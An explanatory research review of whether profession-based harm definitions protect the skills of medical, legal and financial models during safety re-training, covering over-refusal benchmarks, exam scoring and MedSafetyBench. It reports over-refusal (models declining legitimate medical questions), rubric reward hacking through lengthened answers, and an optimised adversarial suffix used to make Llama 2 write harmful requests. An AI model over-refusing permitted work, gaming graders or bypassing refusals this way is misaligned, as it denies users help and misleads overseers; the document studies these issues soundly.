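# Do safety rules written for a profession protect a specialist model's skills?

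## Specialist models, safety training and the claim for professional standards

A specialist model is a general language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, that developers have trained further on the texts or tasks of one profession, such as medicine, law or finance. The general model has usually had safety training, which taught it to decline requests for help with weapons, fraud or self-harm. Specialisation often weakens that behaviour. Developers can then train the specialist to be safe again, which is called re-alignment, but this can reduce the professional skill it gained from specialisation, a loss called a skill regression.

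One proposed remedy is to change the harm definition, the rule for which requests or answers count as harmful. Ordinary safety data pair broadly harmful requests with refusals, and no profession helped write them. Under this proposal, a medical or legal model should learn from a domain-grounded safety specification, a written harm definition based on the profession's own standards or experts. Evidence on whether this protects the model's skills is limited. Most of the experiments use open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and few change only the harm definition.

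### How specialisation weakens safety

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to build a medical model. Some teams take a general model and continue its original training with medical text, as the makers of Meditron did with Llama 2. Others skip this step and train the model to imitate example consultations. A few add reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score.

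According to the model card of *II-Medical-8B*, the company Intelligent Internet started from Qwen3-8B, an open general model from Alibaba. It first trained the model by imitation on 555,000 samples, most of them medical questions with worked reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on hard reasoning problems. The resulting model correctly answers 87.82% of the questions in MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The card lists medical, biological and mathematical sources for the data, but no safety data.

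*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, January 2026) compared II-Medical-8B with its parent, Qwen3-8B, on 2,345 three-turn conversations, each leading step by step toward a request that breaks a Japan Medical Association guideline. Two other language models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). Qwen3-8B averaged 5.60 and II-Medical-8B averaged 4.50. The gap was wider between the 32-billion-parameter versions, where the parent averaged 6.40 and the medical model 4.85.

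Each medical model began as a copy of its partner, so neither size nor the original safety training can explain the drop. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of medical content, because the style of the example answers and the reinforcement learning also changed. The test also mainly measures the loss of refusals that general models already had. Liu and colleagues drafted 3,350 harmful questions from 67 guidelines and kept the 1,935 that at least two of five general models refused, which removed most of the questions that breach Japanese medical ethics but that general models readily answer.

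A model's refusals weaken even when the new training data, such as medical texts, are entirely harmless. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study this problem in medical, legal and financial models in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the researchers trained on only 100 ordinary instruction examples, and even when they chose the 100 that conflicted least with the earlier safety training, more than 52% of harmful requests got through afterwards.

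*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) gathers the main explanations for why further training can weaken a model's safety. Safety training may shape only the first few words of an answer, or sit in a small share of the parameters, where later training easily overwrites it. The model may also revert toward what it learned in its original training, which was far larger. Shi and colleagues found a simpler cause in HealthCareMagic-100k, a common medical dataset. Its answers are often unsafe, and a model trained to imitate them learns their faults. They had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rate all 100,000 answers, and it rated only 27.68% as relatively safe.

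Fine-tuning does not always leave a model less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small general models on harmless tasks. Safety dipped early and then mostly recovered, and both of the 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they had begun. The researchers also found that an automated safety judge marked incoherent one-letter replies as unsafe, so some reported losses of safety may be losses of coherence. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up move safety scores by surprising amounts.

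Safety results for UltraMedical, a medical model built on Llama 3.1, differ sharply between two papers. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 1,100 dangerous medical questions to it and got unsafe answers to 61.2% of them, against 1.6% for the general Llama model of the same size. Another medical fine-tune of that Llama model gave unsafe answers to only 4.8%. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found UltraMedical consistently safer than its general counterpart. Specialisation often makes a model less safe, but how much less depends on the training recipe and on the test.

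### Re-alignment and two ways of doing it

Developers can re-align a specialist model by changing its weights directly. Chhabra and colleagues, for instance, copy the internal direction that governs refusal from the general model into the specialist, and Zhao, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *The Forgotten Shield*, blend the parameters of safe and medical models. More often, developers train the specialist on new safety data, where the choice of a harm definition is most visible. This training mostly takes one of two forms.

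Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. For a question *x* and an answer *y* of *d* tokens (words or pieces of words), it lowers the loss −(1/*d*) Σ log P(*y*ⱼ | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ⱼ₋₁), which is large when the model gives the next token of the example a low probability. People or another model write the answers, so the specialist model learns their wording and habits along with their judgement about safety.

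On-policy training adjusts a model using answers it has written itself, based on either a score or a teacher model's probabilities for those answers. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a copy of the model with the safety policy in its prompt as the teacher, and trains the student to behave the same way without the policy in its prompt.

### One question under four harm definitions

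The differences between harm definitions are easiest to see in a single case: "What dose of paracetamol causes liver failure in a 50 kg adult, and how soon must treatment start?" A pharmacology student, a nurse on a night shift, a parent who has just found an empty packet, or a person planning suicide might ask this in these same words.

Generic refusal data pair broadly harmful requests with refusals and are not written for any profession. The rule behind them amounts to "do not help anyone injure themselves or others". A question that joins a drug, a body weight and organ failure looks a lot like a request for a lethal dose, so a model that has learned the rule from such pairs will probably decline. The student then gets no exam answer, and the parent isn't told how soon treatment must start. This is over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful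 one. Li and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model that screens requests, blocked 74 of 1,000 harmless clinical questions, including a toxicology teaching question about substances that cause a brief loss of consciousness.

A constitution is a short list of general principles that developers use to guide a model or to generate and judge its training data. The method goes back to Constitutional AI (2022), the first work in the lineage given in *SpecAlign* (2026). In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers against the principles. The principles can come from a profession. For a mental-health chatbot, *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaced "Prioritize safety and avoiding harm" with "Use professional help for serious mental health concerns". A medical constitution might draw on the American Medical Association's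 principles of ethics, which other researchers have turned into training data.

A medical code gives reasons in both directions on the paracetamol question. The duty to benefit a patient favours stating the treatment deadline at once and asking whether anyone has taken the drug, while the duty to avoid harm counts against helping someone plan an overdose. These principles are so general that the model must decide how to weigh them. Basing rules on a professional code is also a separate choice from deciding what kind of answer they require, and it doesn't guarantee a subtler answer than refusal. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines harm as a breach of the codes of American doctors and lawyers and of the CFA Institute, a body for investment professionals, and presents 2,635 prompts for which refusal is the only correct response.

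A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. HealthBench, the medical test that Shi and colleagues use, has rubrics written by physicians, with criteria that add or subtract points. For the paracetamol question, a clinician might give points for a correct threshold for the patient's weight, for the time limit on treatment, and for sending anyone who may have taken too much to emergency care without waiting for symptoms. A wrong figure would lose points, and a bare refusal would earn almost none. Graders rarely have to judge whether the request was acceptable, because the rubric applies to the answer. A clinician who wants the model to be wary of a suicidal user has to include a criterion for that.

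A refusal policy sets out which requests a model should answer, answer with limits, or decline. Toxicologists writing one might choose a limited answer when an anonymous member of the public asks the paracetamol question. The model would explain that treatment is urgent and how to get emergency help, but leave out the exact threshold. The same policy could allow a full answer on a hospital's internal system. If a user has said they want to die, it could require the model to withhold the dose and offer crisis help.

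Wu and colleagues formalize the idea. A policy *C* defines a set of safe answers *S*(*x*) for each request *x* and, for harmless requests, a smaller set *H*(*x*) of answers that are both safe and helpful. A model satisfies the policy if it answers harmful requests from *S* with probability at least 1 − ε and harmless ones from *H* with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε and δ are small tolerated failure rates. Over-refusal is a failure of the δ condition. Whether refusing the paracetamol question counts as over-refusal therefore depends on whether the policy classifies the question as harmful or harmless. If a badly drawn policy classifies it as harmful, a model can satisfy both conditions and still refuse to answer the nurse.

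### The claim and its rival

The case for professional specifications rests on four premises:

1. Re-alignment with generic refusal data lowers a specialist model's professional skill.
2. Part of the loss comes from a harm line drawn in the wrong place for the profession.
3. A professional specification draws the line better.
4. Training on that specification therefore costs less skill at equal safety.

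The least controversial of these claims is that safety training can reduce a model's skill. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) tested ways to restore safety to models with damaged safeguards. The method that restored the most safety in most cases, a form of training on pairs of better and worse answers, also made the models less useful. The size of the loss for a profession depends on which kinds of loss are counted, since a model may refuse more often, lose knowledge or merely give vaguer answers.

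The word "part" in the second premise matters because a better line between harmful and harmless requests will not restore pharmacology knowledge that safety training has removed, though it might recover nearly all of the loss if the model still has the knowledge and withholds the answer. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of withholding. Claude Fable 5, a general model that Anthropic released in June 2026, refused 222 of 1,273 MedQA questions (17.4%), and 92.3% of these refusals were on basic-science questions. It scored 79.7% with refusals counted as errors, well below GPT-5's 96.0%, but 96.6% on the questions it answered. However, Fable 5 is not a re-aligned specialist, and on another exam in the study most of its refusals came back as empty text, which suggests a block outside the model's own answer.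 The example shows how a misplaced line can lower a score, but not how often re-alignment misplaces one.

*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) argues for using professional knowledge to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. It reasons that in a specialist field, correct answers and correct safety judgements both depend on the field's own knowledge, and that a general model without it cannot tell a dangerous answer from a mistaken refusal, so its guidance puts both skill and safety at risk. This is a good reason to expect generic safety training to make mistakes on technical points, but a weaker reason to expect a written document to fix them, because a page of principles is no substitute for knowledge of a field such as toxicology.

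Generic safety rules can also be too permissive. Zhao and colleagues separate general harms, such as bomb-making, from medical ones, such as using patients' testimonials to fabricate a success story for an experimental Alzheimer's treatment. Generic refusal data may not cover medical harms at all. Changing the rules to refuse such requests improves safety but doesn't improve the model's skill, and may reduce it. Only the part of the correction that allows legitimate requests can restore skill.

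The phrase "draws the line better" is also a problem, because members of the same profession disagree with one another. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, point out that neither medicine nor law has a single ethic that all its members accept, and that the accepted ones change over time. On the paracetamol question, a clinician's rubric may reward an exact toxic dose, while Li and colleagues, whose benchmark was reviewed by people with medical backgrounds, list specific drug doses among their examples of guidance that could be used directly to cause harm. Since both are medical definitions of harm, the comparison in the fourth premise has to measure "equal safety" with one test for both models, preferably one that neither training set was written to match.

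If models trained on professional specifications do keep more skill, a rival explanation is that their safety examples are fewer, narrower or written differently, and that such examples would preserve the same skill under any definition of harm. A team writing safety data for cardiologists will tend to produce a smaller set than a general collection, on fewer subjects and with fuller explanations instead of curt refusals. The amount of safety training, the range of harms and subjects it covers, and the wording therefore all change along with the definition. With those three held equal, the professional definition should still preserve more skill if the claim for professional standards is right, but not if the rival explanation is.

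The rival explanation already has some direct support. Shi and colleagues train their medical models on a weighted sum, ρ × (loss on safety data) + (1 − ρ) × (loss on medical data), and find that moving ρ between 0 and 1 trades medical capability against safety, even though the definition of harm stays the same. The wording of the training answers is also a plausible cause. The experiments in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compare answers that contain a refusal statement, a reason for refusing, or both, and measure how often the resulting models turn down harmless requests.

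Wu and colleagues trained the general model Qwen2.5-7B on one safety policy in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning cut the average rate of unsafe behaviour from 31.52% to 8.03%, but it also lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, from 51.70 to 45.95. On-policy training cut unsafe behaviour slightly further, to 6.95%, and left the exam score at 51.25, avoiding more than nine tenths of the loss under the same policy. The on-policy version also used only the training requests on which the policy most altered the model's behaviour, so the training method may not explain the whole improvement. Both the model and the exam were general rather than specialist. Still, method and data selection together made a difference of over five points, so any comparison of harm definitions has to hold both fixed.

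## What counts as a loss of professional skill

Supervised fine-tuning did more damage to Qwen2.5-7B when Wu and colleagues repeated their comparison using a medical policy. Accuracy on MedQA fell from 58.92% to 45.95%, or 165 fewer right answers among the exam's 1,273 questions. That drop alone does not show what went wrong. The model may have lost some medical knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge but decline to use it. On tests with written answers, it may also give much the same advice as before in a form that earns fewer points.

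### Wrong answers, refusals and changes of style

A knowledge loss is a wrong answer, or failed reasoning, on a question the model used to get right. A refusal loss occurs when the model declines a legitimate question it could have answered. A style loss occurs when a grader marks down an answer whose substance is intact, for instance because it is shorter or full of warnings. On the paracetamol question, the three losses would be giving the wrong toxic threshold, declining to give one, and giving the right one beneath a paragraph of disclaimers.

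A better definition of harm should affect refusals most directly. If a professional policy classes toxicology teaching questions as harmless, training on it no longer rewards the model for refusing them. The definition might also partly affect style, since a policy can state when an answer needs a warning and when a clinician can do without one. But rewriting the example answers under the old definition might improve style just as well.

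Knowledge should respond least, but a wrong answer does not prove the model has lost the knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

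To find out whether the facts had disappeared, the researchers briefly retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. It scored nearly 100% when they did this after the first 150 steps of the new training, and 96% when they did it at the end. Since the retraining contained none of the test questions, the model must have kept almost all the facts but stopped using them for that task. Invented biographies are much simpler than medicine, so a re-aligned medical model could recover a far smaller share of its knowledge.

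Two changes to the training procedure helped in that study, and neither addresses what counts as harmful. Mixing some of the old data into the new training restored performance. Freezing the model's lower layers partly restored it, raising accuracy from 11% to 44%, while other techniques reached at most 22%.

### Splitting a loss of 60 answers

Suppose a medical model answers 700 of 1,000 exam questions correctly before re-alignment and 640 afterwards. It now refuses 50 questions, 35 of which it used to get right.

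| Outcome | Before re-alignment | After re-alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 640 |
| Wrong | 300 | 310 |
| Refused | 0 | 50 |

Refusals account for 35 of the 60 lost answers, and wrong answers for the other 25. The remaining 15 refusals did not lower accuracy, because the model was already getting those questions wrong. Accuracy is now 64.0% over all 1,000 questions and 67.4% over the 950 that the model answered. Okonkwo and colleagues gave both kinds of figure for Claude Fable 5, which made its refusals visible.

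To measure the loss of knowledge, researchers need the result for each question before and after training, not just two averages. The gap between 67.4% and the original 70.0% equals that loss here only because the model used to get 70% of the refused questions right, so its earlier score on the other 950 questions was also 70.0%. If it had used to get all 50 refused questions wrong, its earlier score on the other 950 would have been 73.7%, and all 60 lost answers would be wrong answers. The two figures after re-alignment would still be 64.0% and 67.4%.

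The figure of 25 is also a net one. The model might have started to fail 60 questions and learned to answer 35 others.

A better harm definition that removed every unnecessary refusal in the first version of the example would recover about 3.5 of the 6 lost points, and probably slightly less, since the model has also become a little less accurate on the questions it attempts. The figure could be higher, because a model that has learned to avoid a topic might choose an innocuous wrong option instead of refusing, which would look like ordinary ignorance in the exam results.

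Wu and colleagues do not separate refusals from wrong answers in their main results on the professional exams, but their finance experiment allows a rough estimate of how much refusals could have lowered the score. Supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy on FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about company filings, from 42.00% (63 right answers) to 35.33% (53). On a separate set of harmless financial requests, the share that the model fully answered fell from 99.94% to 85.63%. If the model had declined FinanceBench questions at the same rate, it would have refused about 21 of them and lost about nine right answers, nearly the whole drop. It probably refused fewer, because questions about a company's accounts seldom look dangerous. The published averages are about equally consistent with a loss mostly from refusals and one mostly from mistakes.

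### What multiple-choice exams miss

MedQA and MedMCQA, a larger set drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, are popular because a program can mark them without a judge. Their questions usually have four options, which makes knowledge losses look smaller than they are. A model that has forgotten the answers to 100 questions will still get about 25 right by guessing. In the invented example, 25 extra wrong answers would mean the model had lost the knowledge behind about 33 questions.

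A model can score much higher on legal exam questions when it has fewer options to choose from. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) draws 2,841 open questions and 4,696 multiple-choice ones from 340 University of Zurich law exams. On a subset of 385 questions, it varies only the number of options. GPT-4.1 scored 58.02% with four options and 26.30% with 32.

Blind guessing explains only part of that fall. With *k* options, a model that knows a share *s* of the answers and guesses the rest scores *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*. Solving for *s* gives about 44% with four options and 24% with 32. If guessing were the only difference, the two figures would match. The model must have been using partial knowledge to eliminate weak options, which is harder with 31 wrong ones. A lawyer answering a client's open question has no options to eliminate. Qwen2.5-7B, the model in Wu and colleagues' legal experiment,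 scored 42.00% on the four-option questions after their on-policy safety training. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the original version of the same model scored 16.67 out of 100 on the open questions. The two scales are not directly comparable, but a model this weak at open legal reasoning could lose much of that ability with little change in its multiple-choice score.

The marking method matters too. Many test programs ignore the model's written answer and record whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its first token, so a refusal cannot show up. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared this method with reading the written answers. Llama2-7b-Chat, a small model Meta released in 2023, refused in writing to answer every "moral scenarios" question in MMLU, a broad exam, but the letter method still recorded a choice for each.

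Over the whole exam, the same model scored 41.0% from its written answers and 34.9% from the letters, and the two methods disagreed on 51.4% of questions. So the letter method missed refusals in one subject and underrated the model overall. The disagreement was much smaller for other models, at 13.2% for the largest Llama 2 and about 9 to 15% for three models from Mistral. Wang and colleagues found the problem worst in models with heavy conversational or safety training. This complicates studies of re-alignment, because safety training could change how well the letter method works between the first and second measurements.

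Multiple-choice exams miss style losses almost completely. A model can become too vague to help a nurse and still pick the right letter.

### What graders reward in open answers

Open-ended tests can detect that vagueness, but their scores also depend on habits that have little to do with medicine, most clearly the length of answers. Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, where each of the physicians' criteria carries between −10 and +10 points according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model with 31 billion parameters, therefore adjusts each score to a standard length of 2,000 characters. The adjustment is 7.84 points per 1,000 characters on the hard version of HealthBench and 2.94 on the version for professionals.

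KMed-31B's answers to the hard questions averaged about 4,100 characters, so the length adjustment lowered its score by roughly 16 points to 25.25. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,700 characters, and the adjustment raised its score by about two points to 41.21. If safety training shortened a specialist's answers by 1,000 characters, its unadjusted score could fall by nearly eight points even if the model had lost no knowledge.

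Whether such a fall in score would be unfair depends on what the model left out. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested six AI judges on answers from writers with different habits. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher. But writers who averaged about 230 characters did as well overall as writers who averaged about 520, with mean scores of 0.875 and 0.868. The judges gave points for the criteria an answer covered, and longer answers to the same question usually covered more. So a re-aligned model that says the same things in fewer words should lose no points, and one that drops the treatment deadline deserves to lose some. These answers were far shorter than typical HealthBench answers, so the result may not carry over to answers of several thousand characters.

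Length can also raise a score without any gain in skill. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training against rubrics. Longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but did no better on those that require something to be absent. Each added claim also carried some risk of error.

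Hedging is a more likely side effect of safety training. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every AI judge it tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, whether or not they were correct. A specialist model that learns to add "this may vary between patients" could lose points for a true and useful remark. Scores can also depend on the judge. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-4o was the most generous of four judges on law answers, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were stricter. Three legal experts who marked the same 50 answers differed by almost two points out of ten on average. Comparing a model before and after safety training therefore requires the same judge both times, though that judge may still react to the model's new style.

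Some scores combine safety with skill by design. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives an open answer zero if it contains any safety-critical error, however good the rest is, and adjusts the scores of other answers for length. This makes sense when choosing a model for a hospital. But if a model made fewer dangerous mistakes and knew less medicine after re-alignment, its total score could stay the same.

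### Over-refusal tests and Health-ORSC-Bench

Over-refusal tests count how many harmless requests a model declines, which is the kind of loss that exams are worst at detecting. The largest for health, *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), has 31,920 borderline prompts classed as benign.

Zhang and colleagues began with 2,306 harmful health requests from seven existing datasets. They had Kimi-K2, a Chinese open model with few safety restrictions, rewrite them as 39,886 supposedly harmless prompts. They kept those that at least four of seven moderation models classified as not harmful, then tested 30 models, most of them from 2025. The prompts that ten or more models refused, about 1,000 in total, make up a "hard" subset.

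On this hard subset, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B refused 81.1% of prompts, GPT-5 refused 66.8%, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max refused 0.1%. Four of the five medical models refused fewer than 15% of prompts: Meditron-7B (6.9%), BioMistral-7B (10.3%), AlpaCare (12.4%) and Clinical Camel (14.9%). The fifth, Google's MedGemma-4B, refused 47.6%, close to the 51.0% refused by Gemma3-12B, a larger general model from the same family.

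The medical models also turned down relatively few of the openly harmful requests. The low figures therefore fit a general loss of refusals, and do not mean that medical training gives a model better judgement about which requests are legitimate. Answering more often did not make the models more useful either. Zhang and colleagues had another model, Grok-4, judge whether answers were both safe and at least partly helpful. Judged by refusals alone, Meditron-7B would have looked like one of the best models in the study, but fewer than 10% of its answers to the hard prompts passed, against about 70% of Qwen-Max's.

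The 80% figure greatly overstates how often the models refuse ordinary health questions, because the hard subset consists of prompts that many of these same models refused. The researchers detected refusals by searching for key phrases, which can miss an evasive answer and can count an apology followed by real help as a refusal.

A more serious problem is that the prompts may not be harmless. Human annotators checked a sample of the original harmful requests but not the rewritten ones, and Kimi-K2 was instructed to keep the original intention while avoiding wording that would trigger moderation. Fifteen models refused a request for a way to reinterpret the colours in skin images so that they support "an illusory melanocytic story". This reads like a request to fake evidence about a pigmented lesion, and a dermatologist might well think the refusals correct. The benchmark supports the claim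 that models differ enormously in how they treat odd, suspicious-sounding medical requests better than it supports the claim that they refuse four in five legitimate ones.

Professional disagreement about what is harmful also affects over-refusal tests. *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models* (Corbeil, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes a safety policy for patients under which models should not suggest dosages. A model that followed this policy would do badly on dosage questions in a test written for clinicians. On a general test, Corbeil and colleagues also allow for partial refusals. They average a judge's score over ten runs and class each answer as a full refusal, a partial refusal or compliance, which captures limited answers that a yes-or-no count would misclassify.

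Health-ORSC-Bench does not test any specialist model before and after re-alignment, which is its main gap as evidence for the claim about professional standards. The 30 models it tests include five medical models but none of the general models that developers built them from. Its published results therefore cannot show whether generic safety training causes over-refusal in a specialist or whether a professional specification prevents it, though an experiment on these questions can use the benchmark to measure over-refusal.

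### The margin of error of one score

Even a well-chosen test has a limited number of questions, and another set of equally hard ones would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

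and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that.

A score of 59% on MedQA's 1,273 questions has a standard error of √(0.59 × 0.41/1,273), or about 1.4 points, and a margin of about ±2.7 points. A score of 42% on a 150-question test such as FinanceBench has a standard error of about 4 points and a margin of about ±8 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also gives a standard error of 4 points for a 164-question programming test at 50% accuracy.

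The 13-point drop on MedQA after supervised fine-tuning is far too large to be due to chance in which questions the test included. The on-policy version scored 57.27%, only 1.65 points below the original, which is within the margin of error of a single score. On FinanceBench, even the 6.67-point drop after supervised fine-tuning is inconclusive, because the original model's range of about 34% to 50% overlaps the fine-tuned model's range of about 28% to 43%. Comparing the two models question by question would usually give a tighter margin, but that requires more than their average scores.

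Even on larger exams, the gap between two models with close scores can be statistically insignificant. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

The formula also gives too small a margin when questions are related. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the simple one. LEXam's 4,696 multiple-choice questions are also related, because Fan and colleagues produced them by recombining statements from 398 multiple-choice and 363 true-or-false questions. A margin calculated as if they were independent would be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model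 evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

"No significant drop" is a weak claim when the test is small. A result is significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, and chance can produce large differences in scores on a small test. Suppose re-alignment lowers a model's true accuracy from 42% to 37%. If researchers compare the two scores on 150 questions as if they came from separate samples, they will find a significant drop only about one time in seven. The other six times, they could truthfully report no significant loss of skill, although the model had lost about one in eight of its right answers.

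Even identical scores don't rule out a loss of skill. In Wu and colleagues' finance experiment, the on-policy model and the original both scored 42.00% on FinanceBench. If those scores are treated as two separate samples, the true loss could still be as large as about 11 points. On MedQA, where the observed drop was 1.65 points, the same calculation gives a range from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 5.5.

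Researchers can support a claim that skill has survived by deciding before the experiment how large a loss they would tolerate, then checking that the whole range of plausible losses stays below that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses limits of this kind to test whether a model's behaviour has stayed the same. With a tolerance of two points, and without the question-by-question results, neither the FinanceBench score nor the MedQA score would be enough to show that the on-policy model had kept its skill.

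## Constitutions built from professional codes

A fair test of a professional definition of harm would train the same specialist models on either general safety data or data drawn from a professional code, then give both versions the same exams. Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024) nearly did this in *MedSafetyBench*, using the ethical principles of the American Medical Association (AMA). The result is early and comes from small models that are now very old, but the two training sets are unusually well matched. The medical set improved safety more than the general set. Neither set lowered exam scores, so there was no loss of skill for the professional definition to prevent.

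### From a principle to a training example

The AMA adopted its Principles of Medical Ethics in 1957 and last revised them in 2001. Each of the nine principles states in one sentence a physician's duty to patients, colleagues or society, such as being honest in professional dealings or supporting everyone's access to care. Han and colleagues count a model as medically safe if its output is consistent with these principles.

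Supervised fine-tuning needs questions with answers to imitate, so it cannot use a sentence like that directly. The researchers gave GPT-4 one principle at a time and asked it for questions that violate the principle and name specific diseases, drugs or procedures. One question was how to manipulate blood tests so that a patient's HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, looks lower than it is. GPT-4 then wrote a reply that declines the request and briefly explains that false results could lead to misdiagnosis and the wrong treatment. The researchers checked the questions and replies by hand, corrected the poor ones, and trained medical models to reproduce the replies.

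GPT-4 supplied half of the 1,800 requests. The other half came from Llama-2-7b-chat, which refused to write them until the researchers added a string of text that a program had optimised to make it comply. The researchers used 900 requests for training and 900 for testing.

This procedure can only turn a principle into examples of requests to refuse. The fifth AMA principle tells physicians to "make relevant information available to patients, colleagues, and the public", which is a good reason to answer a nurse's question about paracetamol. In the 900 training pairs, this principle appears only through requests that violate it, each followed by a refusal. The pairs repeatedly put medical vocabulary next to refusals and include no legitimate medical question with a full answer. The definition of harm comes from the profession, but the training data omits the part of it that could reduce over-refusal.

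Some of the requests also fit the label "harmful" only loosely. One in the test half asks for humorous comparisons between a patient's symptoms and fictional characters, which a clinician might consider tasteless but not dangerous.

Many clauses of a professional code cannot be turned into a request of this kind. In *TenetBench*, Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) examined 745 clauses from codes of professional ethics and judged that a piece of text could breach only 155, about one in five. Most clauses, such as the AMA's duty to keep studying, govern what professionals do rather than what they write.

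Anichkov and colleagues also wrote 3,433 requests that each conflict with a clause in one of fifteen Russian-language codes. They paired each one with a harmless request that has the same setting, people and constraints, so that only the legitimacy of the request differs. The pairs are a test, but training data built the same way would teach a model what to answer as well as what to refuse. The models that followed the codes best declined the improper requests and still helped with the harmless ones, so some current models can already make this distinction.

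### The matched comparison in MedSafetyBench

Han and colleagues started from three medical models, Medalpaca-7B, Medalpaca-13B and Meditron-7B, built on Meta's first two generations of Llama. To compare two definitions of harm, they trained one copy of each model on 900 general safety examples and another on the 900 medical ones, with identical settings. They drew the general examples at random from an existing dataset, taking 900 to match the size of the medical set. One such example is a request for a plan to kidnap someone, followed by a refusal.

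They then tested the models on four exams: MedQA, MedMCQA, the 1,871 medical questions in a version of MMLU, and PubMedQA, which has 500 yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts. Neither training set lowered any model's scores. A fairly small loss could have shown up on MedMCQA, the largest exam with 4,183 questions, because its margin of error at 50% accuracy is about ±1.5 points, compared with about ±4.4 on PubMedQA.

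This leaves the claim about skill untested, because a better definition can protect skill only if a worse one would reduce it. The training was probably too light to do much damage. The researchers left the original parameters unchanged and trained small added matrices called adapters, which contain only about 2 million adjustable numbers for a 7-billion-parameter model. They went through the 900 examples three times in batches of 128, updating the adapters once per batch, for about 21 updates in all.

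Wu and colleagues, whose medical policy draws on the same AMA principles, recorded the 13-point fall on MedQA after supervised fine-tuning. Their models and data differ too much from those of Han and colleagues for a direct comparison. Still, a medical definition of harm is evidently not enough to prevent a large loss, and using a general definition does not always lead to any loss.

The experiment also did not test for over-refusal, the kind of loss that 900 refusals full of medical terms seem most likely to cause.

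For safety, GPT-3.5 rated each reply to a harmful request from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table shows how much the average rating fell after training, so a larger number means a larger gain in safety.

| Model | Medical requests, general data | Medical requests, medical data | General requests, general data | General requests, medical data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medalpaca-7B | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.93 | 2.08 |
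| Medalpaca-13B | 0.74 | 1.41 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| Meditron-7B | 1.57 | 1.99 | 1.66 | 1.87 |

GPT-4 wrote the medical requests in the table. On the requests that Llama 2 wrote, the falls were smaller, at 0.55 to 0.80 points with general data and 0.74 to 1.10 with medical data. Medical data did better in all nine comparisons.

An advantage on medical requests is unsurprising, since the medical training and test sets were random halves of one pool of requests, whereas the general training and test data came from different datasets. The scoring also rewards any refusal, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

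The advantage on general requests is harder to attribute to medical ethics, since learning to protect patients' confidentiality should not make a model much better at refusing to help with money laundering. A more likely cause is the quality of the refusals, because GPT-3.5 wrote the general ones and GPT-4, a much stronger model, wrote the medical ones. The reply to the kidnapping request cites the model's "programming", while the reply about blood tests explains what would go wrong for the patient. A model may learn more about when to refuse from a reason than from a stock phrase. The harm definition, the model that wrote the answers and the style of the answers all changed together, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

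Most of the advantage on general requests also comes from one model, Medalpaca-13B, where it is 1.07 points, compared with 0.15 and 0.21 for the other two. Han and colleagues tested whether each model improved significantly over its earlier version, but not whether one training set worked significantly better than the other. If medical examples do improve safety more per example, a developer could use fewer of them, which might protect the model's skills.

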